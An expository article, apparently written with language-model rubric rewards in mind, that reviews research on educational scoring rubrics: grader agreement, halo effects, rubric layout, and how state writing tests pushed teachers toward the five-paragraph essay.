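# How scoring rubrics narrow the work they grade: evidence from educational assessment, and what it implies for language models trained on rubric rewards

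## What a scoring rubric is and why examiners adopted it

A rubric is a written set of criteria for scoring work that has no answer key, such as an essay, a speech or a science project. Most rubrics describe what weak, middling and strong work looks like on each criterion. Schools and testing bodies adopted them so that different graders would give the same piece of work the same score. Some developers of language models now use them to score a model's answers during training. Critics have long argued that rubrics make student work more alike and make scores easier to raise by tricks.

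People have long complained that two competent readers can grade the same essay very differently. In 1912 the American researcher Milo Hillegas published a scale of sample passages, ranging from near-gibberish he had made up to prose by Jane Austen and the Brontës. Teachers graded a pupil's composition by comparing it with the samples. *What Is Old Is New Again* (Grouling, 2022) traces the modern rubric back to such scales. The scales did not solve the problem, and forty years later it was still holding up the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American organisation that became one of the main sponsors of research on essay grading. Its report *Measurement of Writing Ability at the College-Entrance Level* (1952) described work on essay examinations as having reached "a stone wall". To get past it, ETS proposed a large study of the nature of writing ability, if it could find the money.

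Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, tried to find out where the disagreement came from. The three ETS researchers gave 300 papers by college freshmen to 53 readers from six fields: college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The readers worked without shared criteria and could give any of nine grades. Of the 300 papers, 94% received seven, eight or nine different grades, and no paper received fewer than five. (E. D. Hirsch, in a passage that the blog post *grading student writing* (2009) reproduces, adds that 101 papers received all nine. The study's own abstract does not give that count, though it would fit the rest.)

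The median correlation between two readers was .31, on a scale where 1 means their grades rose and fell together perfectly and 0 means the grades were unrelated. Squaring .31 gives about .10, so one reader's grades typically accounted for about a tenth of the variation in another's. That is very low, especially since the freshmen varied widely in ability, which should have made agreement easier. But most of these readers did not grade essays for a living, and they graded without instructions. Trained markers at an examination board would have agreed more closely to begin with.

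The researchers then turned to factor analysis, a statistical method that starts from the correlations between every pair of readers (1,378 pairs here) and looks for a few underlying tendencies that could have produced them. If a dozen readers all favour one set of papers and another dozen favour a different set, the method yields two factors. More than half of the variability in grades turned out to be random or peculiar to a single reader. The remainder held a solid core of agreement about general merit, plus five "schools of thought". Broad (2003), in *What We Really Value*, recounts how the team sorted the readers' comments into 55 categories under seven headings, and lists the five factors that came out at the end:

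- ideas: relevance, clarity, quantity, development and persuasiveness
- form: organisation and analysis
- flavour: style, interest and sincerity
- mechanics: errors in punctuation, grammar and the like
- wording: the choice and arrangement of words

The five groups of readers had much in common. Haswell and Elliot (2019), in *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985*, point to an appendix of the 1961 report in which the five factors correlate so strongly that a single general factor would account for what they share. In an earlier and much smaller ETS study, *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) similarly found considerable agreement among 20 readers of 38 essays, along with three weak groupings that they thought might be due to chance.

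### Error, or a difference in values

A test-maker will naturally treat the spread of grades as measurement error. On this view, each paper has a true quality that graders estimate badly, so they should be trained to estimate it in the same way. Diederich had recommended this years earlier, as an examiner at the University of Chicago. In a 1946 article that Haswell and Elliot summarise, he advised that two readers of the same papers should "look for the same things" and use one scale, so that no student would suffer from one reader's quirks. This is a good argument about fairness, because a student whose place at university depends on which lawyer or chemist grades the essay has a real grievance.

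Broad interprets the same numbers as a discovery about readers. The 1961 report itself states that competent readers "will genuinely differ in tastes and standards". On Broad's account, the ETS team had found what educated people value in writing, then discarded that finding to get readers to agree. If a lawyer prizes persuasiveness and an editor prizes style, forcing their grades to match loses something true about the essay.

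The study cannot settle which of them is right. Each reader graded each paper only once, so a careless grade and a firm but unusual conviction look identical in the data, and the abstract lumps the two together. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask the same reader to grade the same paper again. Douglas Finlayson did this with schoolchildren's essays in Edinburgh in 1951. Haswell and Elliot report that he estimated a correlation of about .69 between a single marker's first and second marks. The comparison is rough because the essays and markers were different, but if Diederich's readers were nearly as consistent, a good part of the apparent noise in their grades came from stable differences in taste.

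Broad wants writing programmes to abandon rubrics, but acknowledges their benefits. In the 1960s educators were under constant pressure to judge writing by multiple-choice tests of grammar, which left graders nothing to disagree about. Rubrics gave essay examinations the scientific standing they needed to survive, so examiners often had to choose between grading essays with a rubric and having no essays at all. Rubrics also made grading faster and told students publicly what they would lose marks for.

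Haswell (2014), in *Paul B. Diederich?*, reviews a collection of Diederich's mostly unpublished papers and withdraws much earlier criticism of Diederich, including some of Haswell's own. The analytic scale that Diederich published in 1966 had eight criteria, each with five points, which the grader weighted and summed. Haswell argues that Diederich meant it to give teachers a "common vocabulary" for discussing their differences, not to reduce a paper to one number. The collection supports this, since it shows that Diederich wanted schools to replace marks with folders of evidence about each pupil and once drafted a student profile of 97 items. This improves Diederich's reputation more than the scale's, because weighting and summing the criteria still produces one number, and Haswell concedes that other people used the scale to pass and fail papers.

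### What a rubric contains

The word "rubric" comes from the Latin *rubrica*, the red earth that people once used to mark important things, according to *How To Provide Better Feedback Through Rubrics* (2022) from ASCD, an American association of educators. Popham's *What's Wrong and What's Right with Rubrics* (1997) gives a rubric three essential features: evaluative criteria, definitions of quality, and a scoring strategy. *Guiding Learning And Assessment Through Rubrics* (2021) adds that these features separate a rubric from a simple checklist.

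Here is an invented rubric for an essay on whether a town should close its main street to cars.

| Criterion | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | Clear claim, relevant reasons, and an answer to a serious objection | Clear claim and relevant reasons; mentions an objection without answering it | Claim with thin or stray reasons; no objection | No claim, or a claim without reasons |
| Organisation | Each paragraph makes one point, and the order builds the case | Each paragraph makes one point, in no particular order | Several paragraphs mix their points | No visible order |
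| Sentences | Clear and varied, with almost no errors | Clear, with a few errors that do not slow the reader | Errors slow the reader in places | Errors hide the meaning |

Suppose a pupil hands in a persuasive essay with an excellent argument, muddled paragraphs and clean sentences. In analytic scoring, the grader gives each criterion a separate mark, here 4, 2 and 4, and may add them up to 10 out of 12. In holistic scoring, the grader reads the whole essay and gives it one mark, perhaps a 3, with or without a written guide. Haswell and Elliot's definition of holistic scoring also requires the final score to come from at least two independent readings. In primary-trait scoring, the grader concentrates on the quality that matters most for the task. Here that is the argument, so the grader would give the essay a 4.

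Stephen Wiseman, who ran the marking of school-entrance essays in the English county of Devon, complained in 1949 that analytic marking, which adds up separate marks for different aspects of an essay, often failed to put the obviously best essay at the top of the list. He therefore preferred general impressions for selecting pupils, but thought analytic marking had obvious advantages for teaching.

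Educators now describe that distinction as one between summative and formative use. In summative use, a grader applies the criteria to finished work to award a final score. In formative use, teacher and student apply them to work in progress to decide what to fix. Tierney and Simon, in *What's still wrong with rubrics*, think rubrics are especially useful for the formative purpose, because a description of good work gives a student more guidance than a number. Andrade (2000), in *Using Rubrics to Promote Thinking and Learning*, built an essay rubric of this kind, with separate criteria for reasons supporting the claim and reasons against it, so that students could see they had to address both. The same rubric can serve both uses, and in most classrooms it probably does, so students who receive the criteria as advice know that the same criteria will later determine their grade.

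### Reliability and validity

Reliability is consistency, and ETS was worried about inter-rater reliability, which is how far different graders give the same work the same score or rank. Validity is how far a score reflects the ability or quality that the examiner wants to measure. It is easy to get reliability without validity. ASCD's *Making Assessment Meaningful* describes an early version of a rubric used by Vicki Spandel, a specialist in writing assessment, in which teachers judged the fluency of a pupil's sentences by counting the complex and compound ones. Any two careful teachers will arrive at nearly the same count, but Spandel remarked that Hemingway "wouldn't have gotten very far". Later versions of the rubric replaced the counting with judgements of variety and of how a sentence sounds.

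Validity also depends on how people use the score. Broad credits this idea to the measurement theorists Lee Cronbach and Samuel Messick, who treated validity as a property of the decisions people base on a test, not of the test itself. A mark from the main-street rubric might help a teacher decide which pupils need help with paragraphs but be a poor basis for choosing the editor of the school magazine.

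Messick named two general threats to validity. One is construct underrepresentation, a test's failure to cover part of the ability the examiner wants to measure (the "construct"), which here is the ability to write. The school administrator Franklin Johnson raised this objection to the Hillegas scale in 1913. Grouling recounts his complaint that the scale was useless for judging a composition's content or the originality of its thought, and that using it was like weighing things with a yardstick. The main-street rubric has the same fault, because it has no row where readers from the "flavour" school could credit an essay for being funny or for sounding as if its author meant it.

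Construct-irrelevant variance is the opposite trouble: scores go up and down for reasons that have nothing to do with the ability. Handwriting is the classic case in essay grading. Sometimes examiners have even written it into the criteria. In a British study of the 1930s that Haswell and Elliot describe, teachers scored children's essays for handwriting alongside ideas, vocabulary and grammar, so a child with a neat hand gained marks that a better writer with a scrawl did not. (If the school wanted to measure penmanship too, the marks were fair. Whether something is irrelevant depends on what the examiner set out to measure.)

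A rubric can reduce one of these threats while increasing the other. Fixed criteria give a grader less excuse to reward neat handwriting or opinions the grader happens to share, which reduces irrelevant variance. But the list of criteria is short, and it leaves out whatever else matters about the essay.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Much of the argument over rubrics goes in circles because critics run together three claims about what follows from that short list.

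One concerns teaching. If a rubric decides the grades, teachers may spend their lessons on what it covers and drop the rest. Broad quotes with approval the assessment reformer Grant Wiggins's phrase "Tests themselves teach". Evidence for this has to come from what teachers assign, and stop assigning, in their classrooms.

Another concerns the finished work. Essays written to a rubric may resemble one another more than the same students' essays would have without it. From here on, "narrowing" means this loss of variety. It is a property of a set of essays, so no single essay can show it, however formulaic.

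Rubrics can also be gamed, which means raising a score without improving the quality it stands for. A pupil who has seen the main-street rubric might memorise an all-purpose paragraph that raises and answers an objection, paste it into every essay, and get the top mark for argument without having thought about cars. Wiggins's rule for catching such cases, which appears in a reprint of the ASCD article *Making Assessment Meaningful with Rubrics* (2024), is that the criteria are wrong if a student can score high on all of them and still do the task badly.

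Any of these can happen without the others. If every pupil in a class learns to answer objections and does it honestly and well, the essays will be more alike than before, and they may also be better, without anyone gaming the rubric. Gaming can leave variety untouched if one pupil pads, another recites and a third borrows impressive vocabulary. And a school could drop short stories to make room for argument essays, while the argument essays stayed as varied as before.

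## How rubrics raise agreement between graders, and by how much

Testing bodies have graders use rubrics in scoring sessions, and a good deal of the agreement that people credit to rubrics probably comes from the sessions.

### A scoring session

Suppose a testing body has to grade 20,000 essays on the main-street question on a six-point scale. Staff first write the criteria and describe each score. Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often graders agree. *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*, a guide from the Center for Assessment, an American testing non-profit, gives an example in which developers reworded a criterion to ask for a required concept and two supporting details. Changes of this kind raised agreement by up to 30%.

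Experienced graders then read a batch of real essays and pick samples to show what a 2 or a 5 looks like. ETS wants the experts to agree on each sample's score and to include unusual answers, such as an essay written as a letter, because a written description helps graders least with those.

Graders then need training, even if they are good English teachers, because "content knowledge alone is not sufficient" (ETS, 2010) and they have to learn the procedure for the particular question. New graders study the rubric and the samples, practise, and compare their scores with the experts'. During live scoring, staff mix in essays that experts have already scored. If a grader's scores differ too much from the experts', supervisors may retrain the grader, rescore the work or end the contract.

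Many programmes also have two people grade some or all of the essays independently. If the scores match or differ by one point, programmes commonly average them. If they are further apart, a senior grader reads the essay and decides the score.

Double scoring and resolution reduce the effect of grader disagreement on the final score, but they don't make the graders themselves agree more. Averaging two scores cancels part of the error in each. In a large study by Breland and colleagues (1987), the reliability of a two-essay test rose from .59 with one grader per essay to .70 with two. The difference was larger in Kocakülah (2010), where physics students marked one another's work. The estimated reliability of one student's marks was .14 and .38, while that of the average over all the markers was .93 and .98. Interpreting an agreement figure therefore requires knowing whether it describes single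 graders or averages, and whether the testing body computed it before or after the senior grader stepped in.

That leaves the criteria, the samples and the training as the steps that can raise agreement between graders. Palermo, in *The Quest for Consistency*, written for a scoring company, treats rigorous training and detailed rubrics as equally basic. Their effects are hard to separate because most programmes introduce them together, but the most striking numbers concern training. Reddy and Andrade (2010), in *A review of rubric use in higher education*, describe work by Boulet and colleagues on patient notes written by medical graduates. In a pilot, disagreement between graders accounted for 76% of the variance in scores. After the team doubled the length of grader training, the figure fell to 12%. The programme was also changing its rubric around the same time, so training may not explain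 the whole drop.

Other evidence about training is less encouraging. *Improving Reliability in Assessing Integrative Learning Using Rubrics* (2023) criticizes much of the literature for recommending group training as best practice without showing that it works. Rezaei and Lovorn (2010), in *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, cite research suggesting that the effects of training may wear off soon after the session. They also cite a 1984 finding by Davida Charney that superficial features of writing strongly influenced readers despite their training. Training is still the best candidate for the step that raises agreement most, but testing bodies are more confident in it than the published evidence warrants.

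### Four measures of agreement

*Exact agreement* is the percentage of papers to which two graders give the same score. *Adjacent agreement* is the percentage on which they come within one point of each other, exact matches included. *Correlation* measures whether their scores rise and fall together. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far exact agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

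Here p_o is the share of papers on which the graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each gave every score as often as before but assigned the scores to papers at random. p_e equals the sum, over all possible scores, of the share of papers one grader gave that score multiplied by the share the other gave it. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for agreement below it.

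Suppose two graders score essays on a six-point scale without reading them. For each essay, each grader tosses a coin and writes down 3 for heads or 4 for tails. They will never be more than a point apart, so their adjacent agreement is 100%, and a testing body that reported only that figure could present their grading as perfect. They will give the same score about half the time, but chance agreement is also (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, so kappa is (0.5 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.

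The other measures have blind spots of their own, which the two further invented pairs in this table bring out.

| Pair of graders | Exact | Adjacent | Correlation | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both toss a coin between 3 and 4 | 50% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| One spreads scores evenly from 2 to 5; the other always gives a point less | 0% | 100% | 1 | −.23 |
| Each gives a 4 to nine papers in ten and a 3 to the rest; they match on 86% | 86% | 100% | .22 | .22 |

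The harsh grader's scores correlate perfectly with the lenient grader's, but the two never give a paper the same score. Rezaei and Lovorn object to correlation as the usual measure of reliability for this reason, since it shows whether graders rank papers alike but not whether one is harsher. The last pair match on 86% of papers and still get a poor kappa, because two people who nearly always give a 4 will usually match whatever they think of the essays. Some critics of kappa find that unfair to graders whose essays really are all alike, but high agreement on such essays is little evidence of how the same graders would handle a varied set.

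Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, calls it "at best imprecise" to speak of inter-rater reliability as one thing. The right measure depends on what the scores are for. Reddy and Andrade, drawing on a study of library skills by Megan Oakleaf, suggest that correlation may be enough when graders add the scores for each criterion into a total. But if a teacher tells a student whether she has met a particular criterion, graders ought to agree on the score itself.

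### What levels of agreement researchers find

Later writers usually cite a 2007 review by Jonsson and Svingby for the claim that rubrics make grading more reliable. According to Rezaei and Lovorn, that review also found that graders using a rubric agree with their own earlier marks (a reliability of about .70) more than they agree with each other. The HEQCO (2020) guide, from Ontario's higher education quality council, draws partly on the same review. It says that analytic rubrics are often more accurate for judging individual students, while holistic ones are thought to be cheaper for judging whole populations. Researchers in this field have mostly reported simple percentage agreement, probably because it is easy to calculate, but graders can easily score well on it by chance, as the coin-tossers show.

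Reddy and Andrade reviewed 20 studies from universities. They take 70% agreement as the usual standard, and the few studies that reported reliability mostly met it. A Canadian professor's assessments of 100 students' portfolios agreed with the students' own assessments 75% of the time on average. Two researchers who graded 100 student speeches reached a reliability of .96 for the total and between .82 and .97 for each criterion. Those two graders also wrote the study, so they presumably knew what they meant by each criterion. Reddy and Andrade say that more than half of the 20 studies used weak methods and that most researchers studied their own classrooms.

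Their review also includes a study by Oakleaf in which 25 people, in groups of five, graded 75 pieces of student work with a rubric. Agreement within the groups fell well below the kappa of .70 that she considered acceptable. For *How Raters Differ*, Sollerman had six experienced teachers in Sweden rate 74 students' oral mathematics using shared rubrics from the national test. Exact agreement was low, adjacent agreement was modest, and the teachers differed systematically in where on the scale they placed students.

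Two small university studies show how much reported agreement depends on the measure used. García-Ros (2011) reported 98% adjacent agreement on oral presentations, but 66% exact agreement and a kappa of only .36. Stellmack and colleagues (2009) had three graders mark 40 introductions to psychology papers, and reported 90% adjacent agreement but only 37% exact agreement. Both rubrics had four levels, and two graders choosing among four levels at random would come within one level of each other 62.5% of the time, so 90% is less impressive than it sounds. When Stellmack's graders marked the same introductions again, they matched their own earlier scores 78% of the time, so they were more consistent with themselves than with each other.

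The newest review, Ellison's *A systematic review of rubric types and their influence on marking* (2026), covers 63 studies from 21 countries, published between 2011 and 2024. Ellison finds that rubrics promote consistent marking, but the evidence is mainly the perceptions of staff and students. Those perceptions are useful, particularly on fairness, but people can feel that marking is consistent when it isn't. Ellison also looked for the most effective rubric design and did not find one. Only 39 of the 63 papers described their rubric fully enough to classify it, and the successful rubrics had no common design.

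The evidence above doesn't measure how much a rubric raises agreement, because that requires graders to score the same work with and without one. Few researchers have made that comparison. Diederich's readers can't serve as a baseline, because they lacked training as well as a rubric.

### Two planted essays

Rezaei and Lovorn did make the comparison, and the result surprised them. They wrote two essays answering a question about the history and effects of economic globalisation and the role of information technology in outsourcing. One was fluent and free of errors but cited no sources and, by their account, did not properly answer any part of the question. The other answered every part and cited its sources, but the researchers had planted 20 errors of grammar, spelling and structure in it.

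About 330 students each graded one of the essays out of 100, first without a rubric and then with one. Some were studying education, and most of those already worked as teachers. The others were studying business and marketing. The rubric gave 25 points each to organisation, synthesis of the argument, and understanding of globalisation, 15 to citing sources, and only 10 to mechanics. If graders followed it, the complete essay should have scored much higher.

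| Graders and essay | Mean without rubric | Mean with rubric | Standard deviation without | Standard deviation with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education students, fluent essay | 79.6 | 68.0 | 10.5 | 15.1 |
| Education students, complete essay | 72.8 | 58.5 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| Business students, fluent essay | 67.8 | 58.4 | 10.2 | 14.3 |
| Business students, complete essay | 73.1 | 59.2 | 12.6 | 14.9 |

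Even with the rubric, the education students gave the fluent essay 68.0 and the complete one 58.5. The business students scored the complete essay about five points higher when they graded without a rubric, but scored the two almost equally with it. In both groups, the rubric shifted relative scores slightly towards the fluent essay, although it was meant to do the opposite.

Graders also disagreed more about the same essay when they used a rubric than when they didn't. The standard deviation of their scores, which measures how far scores typically are from their average, rose in all four groups, by roughly half in three of them.

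The scores on separate criteria suggest why. Graders seem to have formed one impression of each essay and scored every criterion to match it. The fluent essay cited nothing, yet graders gave it an average of 8.7 out of 15 for citing sources, and at least one gave it 22 out of 15. The complete essay scored about nine and a half points lower than the fluent one overall, but only two and a half of those points came from mechanics. Most of the rest came from organisation, synthesis and understanding.

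The spread of total scores also suggests that graders marked the complete essay high or low on all five criteria depending on whether they liked it. The published figures imply that total scores would have had a standard deviation of about 9.4 if graders who were generous on one criterion had been no more likely to be generous on another. The actual standard deviation was 14.9.

This is a damaging result for rubrics in the hands of untrained graders, but the experiment has serious weaknesses. Everyone graded without the rubric first, so we can't tell how much a second reading alone would have changed the scores. The researchers acknowledge that fluency and knowledge seldom differ so sharply in real essays. The fluent essay also has more content than they suggest. It discusses economic, political and cultural effects of globalisation at some length, so a grader could defend giving it partial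 credit for understanding, though not the marks given for citations.

The figures for separate criteria also need some caution. For the fluent essay they cover 287 gradings, but the two groups who read it had only 156 members in total, and the article does not explain where the other gradings came from. The figures for the complete essay match the number of people in its two groups.

In a follow-up study, *Assessing the Assessment*, Lovorn and Rezaei (2011) gave 55 new and trainee teachers a two-hour workshop on rubrics that covered grader bias, then had them grade the same essays with the same rubric. The spread of scores fell from 16.0 to 10.7 for the fluent essay and from 14.9 to 9.5 for the complete one. The complete essay's mean score rose from 58.8 to 83.1. The fluent essay's average mark for citations, of which it had none, fell from 8.7 to 3.8.

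Lovorn and Rezaei conclude that training made the rubric work. The trained graders did agree more closely, though they were a different and smaller group than the first. But the complete essay's score for *mechanics* also rose, from 4.5 to 7.2 out of 10, which doesn't fit that conclusion because all 20 errors were still there. Perhaps the trained teachers thought errors should lose fewer points. It seems at least as likely that they were still scoring each category from an overall impression, and that the workshop had given them a better one. The fluent essay's total barely changed, from 68.2 before training to 67.3 after.

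### Scores that bunched at multiples of nine

Psychologists call this copying of one impression into every rating the *halo effect*. Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after finding that supervisors' ratings of the same man for intelligence, industry and technical skill were suspiciously alike. The usual remedy is to train the graders, but Humphry and Heldsinger (2014) argued that the rubric's layout was the main cause in one large testing programme.

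About 87,000 pupils across Western Australia wrote a story for the programme's writing test, and trained graders scored each story on nine criteria, most of which had the same number of levels. The total scores peaked at or near 9, 18 and 27, the totals for straight 1s, 2s and 3s. About 55% of pupils had the same score on at least seven of the nine criteria. Reading and mathematics scores for the same pupils had no such peaks, and the pattern recurred five years running.

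In effect, the test sorted pupils into three groups. In one large high school, about 40% of pupils scored within five points of each other, so their teachers learned little about which of them wrote better.

Graders in this programme made an overall judgement of each story before scoring the criteria, so a halo effect was the obvious explanation for the pattern. To test this, the researchers gave each story to nine graders, each of whom scored one criterion without seeing anyone else's scores. The pattern persisted, and Humphry and Heldsinger took this to rule out the general impression as the main cause. That goes a little too far, because a grader who scores only vocabulary still reads the whole story and may still mark it as "a 2 sort of story". But the experiment shows that graders were not simply repeating their own previous marks.

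The researchers then looked at the wording and found that some descriptions overlapped. A story with a beginning and a complication earned a 2 for form, and it would almost inevitably contain two related ideas, which earned a 2 for organisation. Rewriting the descriptions to remove the overlap helped only a little.

The remaining possible explanation was the rubric's grid format. A typical rubric is a table in which every criterion has the same number of levels, usually because a table is easy to draw and read. But graders may not be able to distinguish as many levels of paragraphing as of vocabulary. When a criterion has more levels than they can tell apart, they have to choose between them on some other basis, and the level they have in mind for the whole story is readily available.

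The test's developers went through about 100 pupils' stories and counted the differences in quality they could see and describe. They found seven levels each for vocabulary and sentence structure, but only three for paragraphing, and they gave each criterion in the new rubric the number of levels they had found. When about 72,000 pupils took the test in a later year, the scores formed a single smooth hump, and did so again in the next two years. Scores from the new rubric also correlated at .92 with a ranking that judges made by comparing stories in pairs. Australia later based the writing rubric for its national test on this one.

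The layout very probably contributed to the problem, but the disappearance of the humps is weaker evidence of this than it looks. Once criteria have different numbers of levels, a 2 no longer means the same thing on each, so scores cannot pile up at multiples of nine as they did before, even if graders are still working from one overall impression. The new descriptions were also based on real stories instead of general statements in the curriculum, which alone could have helped. Humphry and Heldsinger present the shape of the distribution as only a symptom, and they do not claim that the finding holds for other tests.

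Internal reliability, which is high when a pupil's scores on different criteria are closely correlated, was about .96 for the old rubric and .94 for the new. The old rubric was defective but scored slightly higher because graders repeated one judgement across nine criteria, which made their scores consistent. A higher reliability figure therefore does not necessarily mean a better rubric.

### Which criteria survive

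An examiner who has to show high agreement can do so most easily by changing what graders look at. Suppose the main-street rubric had one row for originality and another for naming at least two affected groups, and graders in a trial reached a kappa of .25 on the first and .85 on the second. An examiner who must defend the scores to parents will be tempted to drop originality or redefine it as something graders can count. After a few such revisions, the rubric fills up with criteria that are easy to agree on, whether or not they matter most.

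Rezaei and Lovorn collect arguments of this kind from several critics. Alfie Kohn points out that graders agree more easily about spelling and organisation than about other qualities. Grant Wiggins warns that people sacrifice validity for reliability and authenticity for easier scoring. Rezaei and Lovorn's own graders wanted a more specific rubric, and the two researchers wonder whether providing one would leave less room for creativity and critical thinking.

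The 30% gain that the Center for Assessment reports came from turning judgements into requirements that a grader can check. That may be purely an improvement if the question calls for one concept and two details. For an essay, it can repeat the mistake of the early fluency criterion that led teachers to count complex sentences.

There is only indirect evidence that criteria with high agreement between graders crowd out the others. Kohn and Wiggins, as Rezaei and Lovorn report them, argue from experience. To show that rubrics come to favor these criteria, someone would have to follow a set of rubrics through successive drafts and record how well graders agreed on each criterion, how important good judges thought it was, and whether it stayed in the rubric.

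Graders do not necessarily agree more about features that are easy to count. In Rezaei and Lovorn's data, scores for the complete essay varied most on mechanics (32% of the points available) and citations (26%), and less on organisation, synthesis and understanding (17% to 20%). Those graders were untrained, and training might well reverse the order. The Western Australian developers had strong statistical reasons to simplify their rubric, but they kept one that was meant to cover tone, style and voice as well as spelling and punctuation.

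Selection also requires someone to measure agreement and act on the result. Of the 39 rubrics that Ellison could classify, only 12 had gone through any kind of quality check in the study that described them. So in most university courses, a lecturer probably picks the criteria once and never learns how well other graders would agree on them. If ease of agreement decides which criteria survive, it probably does so mainly in large testing programmes, which have to publish and defend their reliability figures.

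## How test rubrics change teaching and student writing

Testing programmes usually publish their rubrics, often with sample essays at each score, so teachers can see in advance what graders will reward. If a school's reputation or a pupil's diploma depends on the results, teachers have good reason to teach those things first. Pupils learn whichever form of essay meets the criteria most reliably, and graders then see that form increasingly often. The process may reinforce itself, because experts choose new sample essays from recent pupils' work.

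Much of this research comes from the United States around 2000. Hillocks (2003), in *How State Assessments Lead to Vacuous Thinking and Writing*, counted 48 of the 50 states with some form of writing test. The main studies asked teachers at length what they taught and why, but did much less to find out whether pupils' essays became more alike.

### Why the five-paragraph essay fits

Many American teachers settled on the five-paragraph essay. The first paragraph introduces the topic, the next three each cover one theme, and the last sums up (Education Week, 2001). Many English teachers use the name as shorthand for dry, methodical writing.

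It suits a typical state rubric well. According to ASCD's *A Guide to Standardized Writing Assessment*, most state tests judge writing by elements such as purpose, organisation, style and conventions (grammar, usage and mechanics). In Pearson's *Rubric*, a guide for graders of Virginia's high-school test, one score covers how a writer focuses, elaborates and structures the writing to defend a clear position.

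Suppose a pupil gets the main-street question after her teacher has drilled her in the form. She writes that the town should close the street to cars because it would be safer, quieter and better for shops. She gives each reason its own paragraph with an example, then repeats the list in the last paragraph. She has taken a clear position, so the essay has focus. The paragraph breaks show its structure. Three reasons with three examples count as elaboration, and she makes few errors in the linking sentences because she has written them dozens of times.

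She also didn't need to know anything about traffic. That matters because, in the tests Hillocks criticises most, neither teachers nor pupils know the topic in advance. A teacher can't prepare a class to write about every possible topic, such as community service, school uniforms or a longer school year, but can teach a form that works for any of them.

The main-street rubric also has a criterion for answering an objection, but a teacher could fit that in by replacing the third reason with a paragraph that begins "Some people may say".

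Formulas do help some pupils. Those who would otherwise write a muddled page do better with five tidy paragraphs, which are also easier to read. Critics object to lessons that teach nothing beyond the formula, because they limit pupils who could do more.

Some teachers and administrators write a fixed essay form into the rubric. *Following the "Breadcrumbs" from Committee to Classroom* (Grouling, 2022) describes a rubric that a colleague sent to all the staff at an American college to get them to teach the five-paragraph essay. It listed the parts of the essay with a blank beside each for points, but did not describe good or bad work. At another college in the same study, the chair of the writing committee gave first-year students a set of open questions, such as whether they had provided concrete examples, and called that a rubric too. Both were classroom documents, so no state test required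 the first college to use the five-paragraph formula.

### Five states with different tests

George Hillocks, a professor of English at the University of Chicago, chose five states whose writing tests differed widely: Illinois, Kentucky, New York, Oregon and Texas. The study involved more than 350 people, mostly teachers and administrators from six districts in each state, and state officials. Hillocks and his assistants also read the scoring guides and the materials teachers used to prepare their classes. His book on the study, *The Testing Trap*, came out in 2002 and the article in 2003.

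| State | What pupils had to write | Interviewees who described teaching by formula |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | An essay in 40 minutes, with no information supplied about the topic | 72% |
| Texas | An essay from a similar kind of question, with almost a full school day to write it | nearly 55% |
| Kentucky | A portfolio of several kinds of writing, on topics the pupils chose, over a year or more | 6% |
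| New York | Four essays, three of them about texts supplied in the exam | 5% |

The formula was mainly the five-paragraph essay, and some districts had made it official policy. A third-grade teacher said of the formula, "we pound it, pound it, pound it!" The head of an elementary school in the same district described plans to start in kindergarten, by teaching children to say they had three reasons for something.

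Neither a short test nor high stakes is necessary for formulaic teaching to take hold. A forty-minute test leaves little time to think, which gives an advantage to pupils with a ready-made plan. But Texas pupils had most of a day, and over half of the interviewees there still described the formula. Hillocks describes the stakes as high in Texas and low in Illinois, yet the formula was, if anything, more common in Illinois.

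A shorter test or higher stakes might still make it worse. Illinois had the shorter test and Texas the higher stakes, so the two effects may partly cancel out in the comparison. Teachers in Illinois were also under some pressure despite the low stakes, since Hillocks found them working to raise their schools' scores. Measuring the effect of stakes would require two states with the same test and different consequences, which this study didn't have.

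What set Illinois and Texas apart from New York and Kentucky was the task and the way graders judged it. Pupils had to argue about a subject on which they might know nothing, and they could get the highest score without giving any evidence. (Oregon would have been a useful fifth case, because some of its questions resembled those in Illinois and Texas, but the article gives no figure for it.)

### Good criteria, weak samples

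In their criterion for elaboration, Texas officials wrote that pupils should develop their ideas "clearly, logically, and completely", which is hard to object to. Teachers learned what this meant from the samples.

One question was whether all teenagers should have to do a year of unpaid community service after high school. The state's scoring guide offered a model of what it called a fully elaborated reason against the idea. The writer argues that students would forget what they had learned, that their college grades would suffer, that some graduates need to earn money, and that some have to help their parents with bills. The writer supports only the point about earning money, citing $350 a month in loan and insurance payments on a Nissan 280 ZX, a car Hillocks doubts is a necessity.

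In one top-scoring essay, the writer argues that three months is too short for students to forget much, then warns that they forget a lot over a three-month summer. The official commentary praised the essay's "convincing evidence". Another writer, who passed, proposed giving the work to people on unemployment benefit. Hillocks points out that this undercuts the writer's own case, because it accepts that the state may pick out a group and make them work.

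Many teachers told the researchers that elaboration mattered more than anything else for passing. One supervisor admitted that she walked round during the exam and encouraged pupils simply to write more, which Texas did not allow.

Much of the blame therefore belongs to the sample essays and the people who chose them. Texas could have picked more demanding samples without changing its criterion. But the essay question limited what officials could reasonably demand. Directors of state tests told Hillocks that they could not hold pupils responsible for content, and they had a point. If graders reward facts about a subject pupils haven't been taught, they reward those who happen to have heard about it, which introduces construct-irrelevant variance. New York dealt with this by giving every pupil the same texts and then requiring evidence.

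New York avoided the five-paragraph formula but could still reward shallow thinking. Tim Newfields's *Book Review* (2006) in Shiken, a newsletter on language testing, reports that Hillocks thought what the state called in-depth analysis often amounted to repeating facts.

### How solid the comparison is

Reviewers differed about how well Hillocks had documented his study. *Testing the Tests* calls the book "meticulously crafted", but Newfields complains that the chapters on Texas and Illinois report percentages of teachers without the number of teachers behind them. If the 350 people were spread evenly, each state had about 70. With groups that small, the gap between Illinois and Texas could be partly due to chance, especially since a district policy would lead all the teachers in that district to give the same answer. The gap between those two states and the other two is far too large to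 be explained by chance.

The low percentages for Kentucky and New York are the shares of teachers who *spoke about* teaching a formula, so they may understate how many taught one. A teacher might use a formula without mentioning it, particularly if most of the conversation was about portfolios.

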